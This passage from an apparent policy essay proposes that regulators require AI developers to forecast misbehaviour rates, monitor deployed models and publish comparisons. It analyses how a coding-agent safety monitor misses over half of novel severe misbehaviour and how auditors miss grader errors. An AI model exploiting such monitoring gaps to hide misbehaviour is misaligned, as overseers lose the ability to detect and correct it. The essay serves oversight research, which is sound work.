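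The regulator can make this harmless by asking for both an expected rate and an upper limit that the developer thinks the outcome has only a 10% chance of exceeding. A proper scoring rule rewards the developer for stating the expected rate honestly. Over many forecasts, about one outcome in ten should exceed the limit. If almost none do, the developer is probably setting its limits too high.

Without a penalty, developers may instead be tempted to forecast too low. A low forecast is good publicity on the day of release, when journalists and customers read it, and any comparison with real use comes months later or never. Ten of the 11 GPT-5.4 forecasts were too low, but this isn't evidence of such a motive, since a faulty replay would have the same effect. A score helps only if the developer cares about it more than about publicity at launch, so the comparison should be at least as prominent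 as the forecast.

Developers can also choose quantities that are easy to forecast. The GPT-5.4 card forecast 99.9534% compliance for harassment. Actual compliance was 99.9366%, so the forecast looks almost perfect, yet there were 36% more violations than predicted. Forecasting that violations will stay "about the same" on average is also easy, because increases in one behaviour can offset decreases in another. The GPT-5.6 card's simulations also covered only Sol, not Terra and Luna, the two cheaper models released with it. Developers can address these problems by fixing the list of models and behaviours beforehand, forecasting the rate of misbehaviour itself, and reporting how much better each forecast was than assuming the previous rate would continue.

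Revision after release is acceptable if readers can see when it happened. Williams and colleagues could report results for both their original and revised forecasts for GPT-5.4 because the entries in an outside registry were dated. The Astra card's dated change log is a good start. According to one entry, OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores after finding a misconfiguration, but the entry doesn't give the old scores. According to another, OpenAI removed a comparison plot to reduce confusion. A reader who wants to check what OpenAI claimed on 3 September needs a copy from that day. Developers could solve this by leaving every earlier version online.

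### When the developer grades itself

Self-grading is the hardest problem for outsiders to fix. OpenAI deserves credit for testing the monitor that rates its coding agents. On 21 real transcripts that OpenAI had labelled as severity 3, the monitor gave that rating or higher 97.6% of the time. It rated each transcript ten times, so this figure comes from 210 ratings of only 21 transcripts. On 63 borderline transcripts, it gave a rating of 3 or higher only 69% of the time.

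OpenAI also removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, to test how it would handle misbehaviour that nobody had described to it. The monitor still rated 95% of the severity 3 cases at 2 or higher, but rated fewer than half of them at 3. OpenAI's human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4. If a new model misbehaves in a new way, the count of serious flags could therefore miss more than half of the cases, and the model would look better than it is. OpenAI says it is developing further stages to pick out unusual cases with lower ratings.

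An outside auditor would have trouble finding the bad responses that a grader missed by reading responses at random. Suppose a grader flags 60 bad responses in 100,000 and misses another 60. The auditor can read all 60 flagged responses to find the false alarms. But a random sample of 1,000 unflagged responses has a 55% chance of containing none of the missed ones, and the auditor would have to read nearly 17,000 on average to find ten. A better method is to run a second grader that flags far more responses and have people read those where the two graders disagree.

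Checking a developer's forecast about a deployed system requires access to private conversations. As a compromise, an auditor could write a grader for the developer to run internally, and the developer would return only the counts and a few redacted examples. The auditor would still depend on the developer to draw the sample honestly. Public datasets of conversations, such as WildChat, avoid that dependence but give less accurate estimates.

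### Duties to forecast, monitor and compare

A regulator that wants to know whether models meet expectations could require developers to make numerical forecasts before release, monitor the models afterwards, and compare the results with the forecasts. The first two duties are of limited use without the third, which requires developers to produce the forecasts and measurements in the same way and publish the difference.

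Monitoring can protect users even without forecasts, because it can catch harm that nobody predicted. OpenAI says it now monitors all outside customers' use of Astra with tools, which takes significant computing power. But monitoring can show that a developer misjudged its model only if the developer had forecast something the monitor measures. Even with both forecasts and measurements for GPT-5.5, OpenAI had no fair way to compare them.

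Under Chan's hypothetical licence, poor predictions could lead to stricter monitoring, so a developer that understood its model well would face lighter monitoring. This would work only if the developer couldn't escape a bad score by changing how it measured the results. A rule could require it to keep the original graders and sampling rules and to publish a result for every forecast within, say, 60 days of release. If it had improved its methods by then, it could publish the new figures next to the old ones.
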